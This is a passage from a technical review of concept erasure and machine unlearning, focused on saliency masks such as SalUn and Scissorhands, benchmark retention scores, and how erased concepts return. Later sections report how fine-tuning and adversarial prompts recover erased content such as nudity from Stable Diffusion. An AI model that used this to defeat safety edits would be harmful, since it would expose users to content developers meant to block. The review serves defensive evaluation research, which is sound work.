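Prototype recovery on CIFAR-100 was 59.0% when only the early stages could change and 25.5% with SalUn's mask. Fewer weights could change in the early stages, but tripling the learning rate there barely changed the result, to 59.4%. The choice of layers therefore had a far larger effect than the choice of weights across the whole network.

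However, the linear probe still found the class just as easily, so SalUn's lower score does not mean that it erased the class. Updating the late layers moves the forgotten images away from their old position in feature space without mixing them with other classes. An audit that used only prototype recovery would have rated SalUn as good as retraining. Habbati and colleagues conclude that deeper forgetting needs a training loss that acts on the features directly, rather than a better mask.

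They limit their conclusions to ResNet-18 classifiers forgetting whole classes of small images. They tested no diffusion model, and they say they do not dispute Fan and colleagues' results for image generation.

### Evidence from other classifiers and language models

In another controlled comparison, the choice of weights did help. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) found that a classifier forgot better with selected weights than with random masks that took the same number of weights from each layer. Because the masks matched layer by layer, the choice of layers can't explain the advantage. By contrast, Habbati and colleagues' random masks matched SalUn's only in total size.

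The two experiments differ in several other ways. Like Scissorhands, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues reset the selected weights before fine-tuning, which makes a bad choice of weights harder to undo. They changed 16% of the weights, while Habbati and colleagues changed half. Their forget set was half of the images in two classes, so the model had to forget particular photographs and still recognise the class. A network may well store information about individual photographs more locally than what it has learned about airplanes in general. They also judged forgetting only by the model's outputs. Habbati and colleagues' classifiers reached zero accuracy on the forgotten class with every mask, so their outputs showed no difference between the masks.

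Whether a mask helps also depends on what else protects the model. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds SalUn's mask to AMUN, a method that fine-tunes a classifier on the forget set together with adversarial images. The mask improved AMUN only when no retain data were available, probably because training on retained images already protects the model enough. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues' ratio mask likewise protected retained images only when there was no repair stage. Habbati and colleagues trained on the retain set throughout, so they tested masks under the conditions where a mask can help least.

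Research on language models has gone further, because researchers can plant a fact in known weights and then check whether knowing its location helps to remove it. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) first tested three existing ways of choosing weights. The researchers used 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors and had the models forget a tenth of them. Each method chose 10% of the "value vectors" in the feed-forward layers, which are what individual neurons add to a layer's output.

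A method can look better just because it stopped at a convenient point, so Lee and colleagues mixed the original and unlearned weights in steps of 5% to create a series of models from barely changed to fully unlearned. They plotted how much each model had forgotten against how much it had retained, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off.

| How the value vectors were chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
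|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activation strength | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random selection did best on both models. WAGLE is the method most closely related to the image methods. Several of SalUn's developers worked on it, and its score is connection sensitivity with a correction for the effect on retained data. When Lee and colleagues tried a smaller budget of 5% and a different unlearning loss, WAGLE had a very slightly larger area than random selection, but it forgot less when each model kept 95% of its general ability. They also ran WAGLE as its developers designed it, scoring individual weights and letting 80% of them change. Random selection did slightly better, at 0.536 to 0.532.

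Poor scores alone could explain these results. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained a model on everything except the forget set, then taught it the forget set by updating only a random 10% of the value vectors, so they knew exactly which vectors had changed to store the new facts. They then made the model forget, updating either those vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning losses and two models, updating the correct vectors had no significant advantage. For example, with one loss on Llama, the area was 0.619 for the correct vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones. They did not run an equivalence test, but the average differences in area were all under 0.01.

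Lee and colleagues suggest that a network can reach the same behaviour by changing many different sets of weights. In another test, they trained each feed-forward layer to reproduce the outputs of the model that had never learned the forget set, and training the wrong vectors worked about as well as training the right ones. Their suggestion would also explain why Habbati and colleagues' classifiers forgot with their last stage frozen. The planted facts are artificial, though, because ordinary training can change every weight. Lee and colleagues also looked only at feed-forward layers.

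In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also used planted facts and reached a more favourable view of localisation. They trained language models on the personal details of invented people, split into groups, and let each group's details change only that group's own random 5% of the weights. An "oracle" method, which was given the locations of the right weights, made the model forget email addresses well and kept most of its other abilities. After further training on other people's details, the oracle's model also leaked the fewest forgotten addresses. SimNPO, the best existing method, worked almost as well at first, but its model leaked more addresses after the further training. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the two methods resisted leaks equally well.

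Boglioni and colleagues also measured how well each method located the weights that contained forgotten details. Their score is the chance that one of these weights showed stronger signs of editing than a weight without such details, so random guessing would give 0.5. The oracle scored 0.915 and SimNPO 0.515.

*LACUNA* compares the oracle with methods that use different training losses, not with the same method using a random mask. It also gives localisation an unusual advantage, because it planted the details to forget and the details to keep in separate weights. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the retained facts could be anywhere, including in the weights that stored the forgotten ones. Nudity and clothed people in Stable Diffusion are surely closer to the second case. The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to, because Lee and colleagues did not retrain their models to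 see whether the forgotten facts came back.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares ways of choosing which parts of a language model to change. Automatic methods trace the parts that most affect the model's answer, while a manual choice is based on an analysis of where the model looks up a fact. The manual choice preserved more of the model's other abilities than causal tracing, one of the automatic methods, or no localisation. But it required a detailed study of one kind of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and nobody has a comparable account of how Stable Diffusion draws a church.

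The advantage over random selection also depends on how many weights are selected. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), changing selected parts of a language model reduced the target ability more than changing random parts of equal size when the selection was small or medium, but the gap shrank for larger selections. This is expected, because a random half of the network includes about half of the highest-scoring weights, while a random 1% includes only about one in a hundred of them. A good score therefore has little room to improve on random selection at SalUn's default of 50%, and should matter far more for ConceptPrune, which deletes about 0.12% of the weights. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues found no clear benefit at 5%.

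### The missing test on a diffusion model

Several things could make the choice of weights matter more in an image generator than in a classifier:

- A classifier can forget a class by changing one label. A diffusion model has to produce a coherent picture of something else, over many steps, and a badly placed change can spoil the picture.
- The prompt enters Stable Diffusion's U-Net through cross-attention at many depths, so the link between a word and a picture has no single late stage like a ResNet's. The U-Net also passes early activations directly to its later layers. Where its forget gradients lie is a separate question that the ResNet figures can't answer.
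- A trained classifier has very small gradients on most of its training images. A diffusion model can never predict the noise exactly, so its gradients stay large and vary with the noise and the step. SalUn's score could be more informative as a result, or just noisier.
- The retain set covers a much smaller part of what the model should keep. Habbati and colleagues trained on every retained class, whereas SalUn's retain set for nudity shows only clothed people. If masks help most when retain data are missing, this is where they should help.

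None of the concept-erasure methods described so far has been tested against matched random masks on Stable Diffusion. The closest test is the comparison with random neurons in *Finding NeMo*, which studied memorised images rather than concepts.

A matched test would use SalUn's loss, its forget and retain sets and a fixed number of steps, and change only the mask. It would compare SalUn's mask with no mask and with three controls. A random mask of the same size would repeat Habbati and colleagues' comparison. A random mask with as many weights in each layer as SalUn's would separate the effect of choosing layers from the effect of choosing weights within them. A saliency mask computed for an unrelated concept, such as a church mask used to erase nudity, would show whether the score selects weights specific to the concept or just weights that are easy to change. Each control would need several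 random draws and mask sizes from about 1% to 50%.

The learning rate needs to be chosen as carefully as the mask, because a single rate could suit one mask better than another. Tuning the rate separately for each mask, or comparing whole trade-off curves as Lee and colleagues did, would avoid this. The measurements would have to cover pictures of related and unrelated subjects as well as the erased concept, with an equivalence margin set in advance for each.

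The comparison requires modest computing. Testing five masks on ten concepts with three seeds takes 150 runs for each combination of size and learning rate. If each run takes the 1,000 steps that Huang and colleagues used to erase nudity with SalUn, the total is 150,000 steps of fine-tuning.

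## How much other content survives

If freezing weights protects other content, masked methods should damage a model less than unmasked methods in the same test. Most such tests are run by people promoting their own method, which they also know best how to tune. The 2024 benchmark *UnlearnCanvas* instead compares nine existing methods on the same set of images. It is an independent test of Scissorhands but not of SalUn, because four of SalUn's six developers also worked on the benchmark.

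### Styles, objects and three scores

The benchmark's developers started with 400 photographs, 20 for each of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs, towers and sandwiches. They used a commercial tool to redraw every photograph in 60 styles, so each picture has an object label and a style label, such as "dogs" and "Van Gogh". Each style looks much the same on every picture, like a photo filter, which makes it easier to recognise than a painter's real work. After the developers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures, a classifier recognised the style in 98.8% of the images the model generated. The same procedure with WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, gave 41.2%, which is too low for measuring damage.

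The developers erased 50 styles and all 20 objects, one at a time. For each erasure they computed unlearning accuracy and two retention scores. If the target is Van Gogh's style, the retention scores are:

- In-domain retain accuracy, the share of images for other styles in which the classifier recognises the requested style.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy, the share of images in which it recognises the requested object.

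When the target is an object, in-domain accuracy covers the other objects and cross-domain accuracy covers the styles. All scores in the table are percentages. Three of the methods are new here. EraseDiff treats forgetting as a constrained optimisation problem, SPM adds small adapters to the network, and SEOT suppresses the unwanted word in the encoded prompt without changing any weights.

| Method | Style forgotten | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object forgotten | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
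|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| Scissorhands | 95.8 | 80.4 | 43.3 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 68.0 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.5 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 |
| EraseDiff | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 |
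| SPM | 60.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 | 71.3 | 90.8 | 81.7 |
| SEOT | 56.9 | 94.7 | 84.3 | 23.3 | 95.6 | 82.7 |

SalUn is the only method that scores above 85% in every column. Concept Ablation, SPM and SEOT preserved other styles slightly better, but they also erased much less of the target concepts, and a method that barely changes the model's output can easily score high on retention.

After Scissorhands erased a style, the classifier recognised the requested object in only 43% of images, the lowest figure of the nine methods. The developers chose to train it for two epochs, which may have left too little time for repair. Scissorhands ranked near the bottom on retention, while the other method that scores weights on the forget set ranked near the top.

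Uneven tuning probably accounts for some of SalUn's lead. The developers ran a grid search over SalUn's mask ratio, learning rate and unlearning strength. They tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for Scissorhands. For Erased Stable Diffusion, they kept the published settings and trained only the cross-attention layers.

### Which methods lead now

The newer methods mostly leave the model's weights unchanged. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) attaches a sparse autoencoder to one layer of the U-Net. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the layer's activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. SAEmnesia trains it with labels so that each object or style gets its own number. To erase a concept, it multiplies its number by a negative value during sampling. Detaching the autoencoder restores the original model.

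On objects, SAEmnesia's three scores average 91.51%, still below SalUn's 94.28%. With styles included, SAEmnesia leads with 94.85%, while SalUn's six scores average 92.43%.

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) raised the score for objects. It uses the autoencoder only to find the parts of an image that contain the unwanted object, then overwrites the activations there with activations from elsewhere in the same image. Combined with an autoencoder called G-SAE, this method averages 95.33% on objects, the highest in the paper's comparison.

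SalUn still retains the most when the erased concept is an object, with 96.4% for other objects and 99.6% for styles, against 96.1% and 95.9% for the new leading method. The new method is ahead because it forgets more (94.0% against 86.9%). Both papers list scores for SalUn and Scissorhands that match the 2024 figures to the last digit, so Cassano and colleagues almost certainly copied them rather than rerunning the methods. The autoencoder methods also had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples of the concepts in the test.

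The average is a crude way to rank methods. An unedited model would score about zero for forgetting and nearly 100% on both retention measures, for an average of about 66%. That is higher than the averages for Erased Stable Diffusion (64%) and UCE (56%) on objects.

The scores also miss visible damage, because a classifier can recognise a style in a picture that looks broken. Cassano and colleagues used a vision-language model to check for artefacts such as grey blobs. It flagged 2% of images from the unmodified model, 49.8% after SAEmnesia's edits and 22.5% with the leading method. The automated count may be far too low, because on a smaller sample most of the 18 human judges saw artefacts in 91% of SAEmnesia's images. Judging by the percentages, the test appears to have used one image of each erased object in each style. If so, it mainly shows what appears in the object's place. The test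 did not include SalUn or Scissorhands.

### Damage to close neighbours

An average over many concepts can hide severe damage to one of them, such as cats when dogs are erased. SalUn could average 96.4% on the other 19 objects even if the classifier recognised 18 of them every time and the last in only 31% of its images.

*UnlearnCanvas* also includes a harder test of whether erasure affects closely related concepts. It erases 50 combinations of an object and a style, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, using the same settings as before. The model should still draw cats in that style and dogs in other styles. The table shows five of the nine methods.

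| Method | Combination forgotten | Same style, other objects | Same object, other styles | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 42.2 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 87.3 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 45.4 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 83.3 |
| Scissorhands | 55.3 | 14.3 | 24.3 | 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 71.3 | 35.2 | 26.3 | 51.5 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 91.4 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 84.4 |

Scissorhands preserves other content almost as well as SalUn on unrelated prompts, but on prompts that share the erased style it keeps 14%, against SalUn's 62%. A test that used only unrelated prompts would have shown almost none of this difference.

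SalUn protected the neighbours fairly well, but it erased fewer than half of the combinations. Forget-Me-Not, which has no saliency mask, reached almost the same trade-off.

The forgetting score in this test also penalises precise edits, because it counts an image as forgotten only if the classifier finds neither the target object nor the target style. If a model prompted for a Van Gogh dog produces a Van Gogh cat, it has avoided the combination as intended, but the image counts as a failure because the style remains. This rule may explain some of SalUn's low score, and some of Erased Stable Diffusion's high score may come from removing the whole style.

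George and colleagues also found that, even after a single erasure, the masked methods Sculpting Memory and ANT damaged related concepts more than general ones. LACU, which trains on neighbouring concepts instead of using a saliency mask, protected related concepts better.

### Mask, retain set or replacement

SalUn's good retention could come from its mask, from the retained images it trains on, or from the replacement it gives the model for the erased concept. The methods in the benchmark differ in all three at once, as well as in loss and tuning, but comparisons with some of them help narrow down the cause.

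Limiting how many weights change is not enough to preserve other content. UCE edits only about 2% of the U-Net's weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5, yet it had the worst retention of all nine methods when erasing objects. SalUn's default mask lets more than twenty times as many weights change. EraseDiff and Erased Stable Diffusion also trained only cross-attention layers, and each kept fewer than half of the styles after erasing an object. A saliency mask could still help by choosing better weights, but these results give no reason to expect an edit to preserve the rest just because it is small.

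Other evidence suggests that the retain set matters. Fan and colleagues include ordinary training on retained images in SalUn's loss, whereas Erased Stable Diffusion needs only the prompt for the concept. SalUn's retain set in the benchmark probably came from the benchmark's own images. If so, each erasure also gave the model extra training on the styles and objects in the test. Consistent with this, the classifier recognised the requested style in 99.6% of images after SalUn erased an object, compared with 98.8% before any erasure. This is only weak evidence, because the gap is small and the two figures may come from different prompts.

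Scissorhands, like SalUn, trains on a retain set, but it retained far less other content. However, Scissorhands first overwrites some weights with random values, so training on the retain set has to repair damage that SalUn doesn't cause.

What a model draws in place of an erased object depends partly on whether the erasure method specifies a replacement. For the benchmark, a classifier labelled the images that appeared in place of each erased object. SalUn, which maps the target to another concept, turned the 20 objects into 11 different ones, and its pictures kept clear outlines and much of the requested style. Erased Stable Diffusion steers the model away from the concept without specifying a replacement, and its pictures became shapeless textures that the classifier mostly labelled "sea" or "trees". If a model learns to produce a texture for one object's name, it may start to do the same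 for similar names, which would help explain why Erased Stable Diffusion kept only 56% of the other objects.

A concrete replacement doesn't guarantee good retention either. For UCE, the developers replaced each object with the next one in alphabetical order (fish with flames, for example), and UCE still retained the least other content. The settings they list for UCE include no concepts to preserve, although the method allows them. SalUn's retention probably depends on having both a replacement and a retain set, but how much the mask contributes is unknown.

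### When the retain set has only one prompt

For nudity, SalUn's retain set is much narrower, because all of it comes from the same clothed-person prompt that replaces the nude prompt. This leaves a loophole in the training loss that no mask can close.

If a model treated every prompt, even "a harbour at dawn", as a request for a clothed person, it would make the same prediction for the nude prompt as for the clothed one. The erasing term of the loss would then be exactly zero, and the retain term would be as low as it was before training. Because training uses only those two prompts, the loss would be the same as for a model that had forgotten only nudity.

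Training is short and starts from a working model, so it is unlikely to go that far. But training can make two particular prompts behave alike by weakening the influence of prompts in general, and the loss doesn't penalize this. The mask limits which weights can change in this way, but it leaves half of them free without checking their role in generating harbours.

SalUn's results after nudity erasure are consistent with this kind of drift. In the *Sculpting Memory* experiments, its pictures had little to do with their prompts. It also matched everyday captions less well than Scissorhands, although both methods trained only on clothed people. This may be because Scissorhands' loss doesn't reward the model for treating two prompts alike, but the methods also differ in many other ways.

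On *UnlearnCanvas*, a retain set covering many styles and objects would have kept the model from learning to ignore its prompts, because a model that did so would do badly on most of the retained images. That would explain how one method can be the best at retaining objects in one test and stop following its prompts in another. A developer erasing nudity could get the same protection by adding pictures of landscapes, animals and buildings to the retain set, each with its own prompt.

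### What a ranking can show about the mask

These comparisons rank complete methods, each with its own loss, training data, layers and tuning. They are good evidence that SalUn, when tuned by people who know it well, can erase a style or an object from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with little harm to the other content on the benchmark's list. Scissorhands damaged enough other content that the comparisons are also good evidence against a general rule that selecting weights protects a model. None of them tests SalUn without its mask, so they can't show how much the mask contributes to SalUn's retention of other content.

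SalUn took 667 seconds per erasure on *UnlearnCanvas*. At that rate, repeating all 70 erasures with every weight free to change would take only about 13 hours of training on one graphics processor, plus the time to generate and classify the test images. Tuning the learning rate again for the unmasked version would multiply the total time, but without that step the comparison would favour the masked version.

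## Whether erased concepts come back

A developer who publishes an edited model can't control what other people do with it. Users can bring an erased concept back by training the model on their own pictures or by writing prompts designed to get around the edit.

A mask could make an erased concept easier or harder to relearn. At 90% sparsity, nine tenths of the weights keep the values they had when the model could draw the concept, so a little further training may be enough to restore it. If so, models edited with sparser masks should relearn the concept sooner, whichever weights the masks select. But if a mask finds the weights that the concept depends on, the frozen weights should be of little use for rebuilding it. An edit with a saliency mask should then last longer than one with a random mask of the same size.

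Concentrating the change in fewer weights could also make it harder to reverse, because later training can move each weight only so far. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 1,000 steps of Adam move a weight by about 0.01 at most. If one edit changes 100 weights by 0.01 each and another changes a single weight by 0.1, the total squared change is the same, but those 1,000 steps could reverse all of the first edit and only a tenth of the second. This advantage disappears if training can restore the concept by changing other weights.

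Experiments on classifiers give both arguments some support. Classifiers unlearned with Scissorhands took far longer to relearn forgotten images than those unlearned with SalUn, but researchers could still recognise a forgotten class from a classifier's internal features, whichever mask they used. The experiments on diffusion models compare whole methods rather than masks, so they test the two predictions only indirectly.

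### Revival after unrelated training

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested seven erasure methods, including SalUn and Scissorhands, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds) or four kinds of unsafe content, such as violence and self-harm. Then they fine-tuned each model on other material of the same general type. For the celebrity test, they used 250 pictures of ten people not on the erased list. Training usually ran for 1,000 steps and changed only small add-on matrices. They wanted to imitate an ordinary update, so they did not choose pictures to bring the erased concepts back.

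The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier or a vision-language model found the erased content before and after the extra training. SDD trains the model to treat the concept's prompt like an empty one. MACE combines a formula-based edit of cross-attention with fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Iron Man | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 0 → 10.0 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
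| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 0 → 13.3 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 0 → 36.7 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 35.5 | 0 → 10.0 | – |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 0 → 0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The extra training brought the celebrities back almost completely, whether SalUn or Scissorhands had erased them. SalUn's results for objects and unsafe content provide little evidence about revival, because SalUn had barely erased them. Its object score before the extra training also has a reported spread of 53 points, so the erasure probably worked in some runs and failed in others.

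Scissorhands is harder to reconcile with the argument that changing the most important weights makes an erasure last. It overwrites those weights with random values, yet the erased faces returned after training on ten other celebrities. That training is unlikely to have restored the old values, so the faces probably returned through weights that the reset had not changed. Scissorhands has a constraint against relearning a concept, but it applies only during the method's own repair stage, not during later training by someone else.

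UCE's results contradict the argument about size. UCE edits only about 2% of the U-Net's weights, yet almost nothing it had erased came back. Even when Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers, which contain all of UCE's edits, the erased celebrities appeared in at most 0.4% of images. This suggests that the erasure did not last merely because later training missed the edited layers. A small edit can therefore last, although UCE hardly reduced unsafe content.

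Suriyakumar and colleagues also noticed that erased objects sometimes appeared in response to prompts that didn't mention them. For example, after fine-tuning, a model prompted for an airplane could draw a car. This happened on fewer than 1% of prompts with UCE, MACE, SDD and Erased Stable Diffusion. SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff did not appear to have the problem.

The extra training pictures were AI-generated. If the original Stable Diffusion produced them, training on them would also have taught the erased model to imitate the original, which could exaggerate how strongly the erased concepts came back.

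How much of an erased concept comes back also depends on the data used to train the model afterwards. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased the style "Abstractionism" from the *UnlearnCanvas* model and then trained the model on other images from the benchmark. The table shows unlearning accuracy, which falls as the style returns. Cheng and colleagues' own method, MiM-MU, trains the model to respond to the concept's prompt as the original model responds to an empty prompt, without a saliency mask or a retain set.

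| Method | Before | After 8 epochs on unstyled photographs | After 8 epochs on a random mix of other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 89% | 82% | 13% |
| SDD | 100% | 90% | 23% |
| MiM-MU | 97% | 90% | 86% |

SalUn's erasure survived training on ordinary photographs but failed within two epochs of training on the mixed images. Training on the mixed images probably made the model follow style names again, including the erased one. The test covered only one style, but it suggests that a developer who checks an erased model against only one kind of later training could badly overestimate how long the erasure will last. MiM-MU, which doesn't use a mask, held up much better on the mixed images, so an erasure can survive this kind of training without one.

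Erasing more concepts can also bring back ones erased earlier. After SalUn erased five more styles in sequence, its unlearning accuracy on the first style fell from 84% to 64%, while MiM-MU's stayed at 98% or higher.

### Why unrelated pictures can restore a concept

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain revival with a simplified diffusion model that predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy image by a single matrix, W. They assume that the erased concept occupies certain directions in image space, C, and that erasure has removed everything W does in those directions. The gradients from later training cover another set of directions, S. They derive this lower bound on the part of the gradient that falls within C:

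size of gradient in C ≥ 2 · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · √γ

γ measures the overlap between S and C. A further bound divides the right-hand side by ᾱₜλ + (1 − ᾱₜ), where λ is the largest variance of the new training images along any direction in C. Unrelated images vary little in those directions, so the loss has little curvature there, and a small gradient can produce a large change in the weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some revival is inevitable whenever S and C overlap at all.

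The bound is weaker than this conclusion. The paper defines γ as the smallest overlap, so γ is zero if S contains any direction at right angles to C. This always happens when the new training covers more directions than the concept occupies, so the bound gives no guarantee in that case.

Later training can also change the erased weights without bringing the concept back. For example, if the new training images are always zero along one direction in C, then at a step where ᾱₜ is 0.75, the noisy image is 0.5ε along that direction. Erasure has set the model's weight there to 0, and training raises it to 2, because 2 × 0.5ε is exactly the right noise. The model now removes everything along that direction and draws nothing there. The theory explains why later training disturbs an erasure, but it doesn't explain why that training should bring back a particular face.

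A less formal explanation fits the experiments better. The network draws all celebrities with largely the same weights, and a method such as SalUn disrupts how those weights respond to certain names. Training on other celebrities improves the general link between names and faces, including for the erased names.

### Projected Gradient Unlearning

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, try to make an existing erasure last longer. Their method adds a short round of "hardening" to a model from which another method has already erased a concept. It first runs the model on prompts for concepts that look like the erased one, and records the inputs to each layer. For each layer, it finds the main directions in which those inputs vary and builds a matrix P that picks out the part of any vector lying along them. It then trains the model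 for 100 steps, changing each gradient to

new gradient = gradient − gradient · P

Suppose a layer has two weights and the recorded inputs all lie along (1, 0). A gradient of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8), so only the second weight changes. The layer's output for an input of (1, 0) stays the same, which protects the recorded concepts during hardening.

Aladawi and colleagues say that gradient projection guarantees that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, but the published algorithm doesn't support that. It projects gradients only during the 100 hardening steps and then returns an ordinary model, which anyone can train without the projection. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the hardening lasts.

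In the test, each Stable Diffusion 1.4 model was fine-tuned in ten stages, on material that gradually became less like the erased concept. The training images came from Stable Diffusion 3 to avoid contamination from the original model. A concept counted as revived once a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score came close to the original model's. The table shows the first checkpoint at which this happened. The Receler method inserts small adapters into the network.

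| Erasure method | Concept | Without hardening | With hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion, outside cross-attention | Van Gogh | 6 | never |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, outside cross-attention | Golf ball | 1 | 4 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, cross-attention only | Van Gogh | never | never |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, cross-attention only | Golf ball | 4 | 4 |
| UCE | Van Gogh | never | never |
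| Receler | Van Gogh | never | never |
| Receler | Golf ball | never | never |

Hardening prevented one revival, delayed another and made no difference to a third. It only narrowly kept Van Gogh's style from reviving, with recognition peaking just under the classifier's threshold at 28.6%, compared with 71.4% without hardening. Both percentages would fit a test of 21 images, in which case one more recognised image would have crossed the threshold. The result also depended on how much of the inputs' variation P covered. The style never revived when P covered 50% or 70%, but it came back at checkpoint 8 when P covered 30% or 90%.

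The choice of protected concepts affected how soon golf balls came back. Protecting pearls, marbles and eggs delayed the revival to checkpoint 4, while protecting tennis balls and footballs delayed it only to checkpoint 2. Aladawi and colleagues reason that the network's layers respond to shape and texture rather than to categories such as sports equipment. Hardening can only protect an erasure that has already worked. When the researchers tried it on a model in which UCE had failed to erase golf balls, a classifier recognised golf balls in 95% of the model's images after fine-tuning, the same as without hardening.

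Hardening takes about six minutes, compared with two hours for Meta-Unlearning, a defence that simulates later fine-tuning during erasure. Aladawi and colleagues did not test SalUn or Scissorhands, but their unhardened models are still relevant to masks. With the same basic method, erasure of both concepts lasted much longer when it changed cross-attention than when it changed the rest of the U-Net. This again counts against the idea that a small, confined change is the easiest to undo.

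### Adversarial prompts and damaged models

An erased model may also fail without further training if someone finds a prompt that still produces the concept. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how often such adversarial prompts succeed against existing methods and against their own defence, AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder to resist adversarial prompts while keeping the model's predictions for 243 ordinary prompts close to the originals. Several of SalUn's developers also worked on AdvUnlearn.

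Each cell in the table gives the attack's success rate followed by the FID on everyday captions, because a damaged model can look robust. Lower is better for both. The unmodified model scored 100% and 16.7.

| Erased concept | SalUn | Scissorhands | Erased Stable Diffusion | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 11.3% / 33.6 | 7.0% / 128.5 | 73.2% / 18.2 | 21.1% / 19.3 |
| Church | 62% / 17.4 | 6% / 68.0 | 60% / 21.0 | 6% / 18.1 |
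| Garbage truck | 42% / 18.0 | 2% / 67.8 | 26% / 24.8 | 8% / 17.9 |
| Parachute | 74% / 18.9 | 24% / 55.2 | 58% / 21.4 | 14% / 17.8 |
| Tench | 14% / 18.0 | 8% / 57.7 | 48% / 18.1 | 4% / 17.3 |

Attacks on SalUn seldom succeeded for nudity or tench, but erasing nudity doubled the model's FID. Across the four objects SalUn erased, image quality stayed good and attacks succeeded 48% of the time on average. Erased Stable Diffusion, which has no saliency mask, had the same average. SalUn did less damage to other images, but its mask brought no visible gain in average resistance for these objects.

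Attacks on Scissorhands had low success rates throughout, but its images were very poor. After it erased nudity, the model produced similar images whatever the prompt. Wu and Harandi had reported an FID of 19.45 for the same task, so the two teams must have used very different settings or implementations. Zhang and colleagues' figures are good evidence that their Scissorhands models were broken, but weak evidence about how a well-tuned one would resist attack.

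Later work treats the low success rate of nudity attacks on SalUn in the same way. In *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025), attacks on SalUn succeeded only 4.2% of the time, but its FID was 67.9. The paper excludes SalUn and the masked method ANT (5.3%) from its robustness comparison because it attributes their scores to excessive unlearning and model collapse.

AdvUnlearn shows that a model can resist these prompts and still generate good images, but how well it resists them depends on which component is trained. Attacks meant to bring back nudity succeeded 21.1% of the time when Zhang and colleagues trained the text encoder, and 64.8% when they applied the same training to the U-Net. Methods that mask the U-Net leave the text encoder unchanged, so they can't gain robustness by training it.

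The protection doesn't work against every attack, however. In *BARRIER* (2026), one kind of attack recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn's model 3.4% of the time, while another kind did so 66.3% of the time. STEREO, a newer defence that also trains against adversarial prompts, held both to 4.2%.

A model with a low attack success rate can also have damage that FID doesn't detect. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) measures whether a model still draws content that often appears alongside the erased concept. On nudity, the unmodified model scored 0.97, AdvUnlearn 0.36 and STEREO 0.11. Yet AdvUnlearn's FID was only 15.5, against 14.1 for the unmodified model. The paper's own method, ReCARE, scored 0.94 and resisted all three attacks in the test at least as well as STEREO, so strong resistance doesn't require losing this much associated content.

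### Blocking the prompt or removing the concept

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure method can work. It can interfere with guidance, so that the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept, even though the model could still generate it. Or it can make the model less likely to generate the concept, with or without a prompt.

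They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three art styles. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept from ordinary prompts and after a search for other inputs that might produce it. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in the models' images. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. (RECE, the seventh method, scored between UCE and Erased Stable Diffusion's full version on the input search.)

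| Method | Ordinary prompts | After input search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
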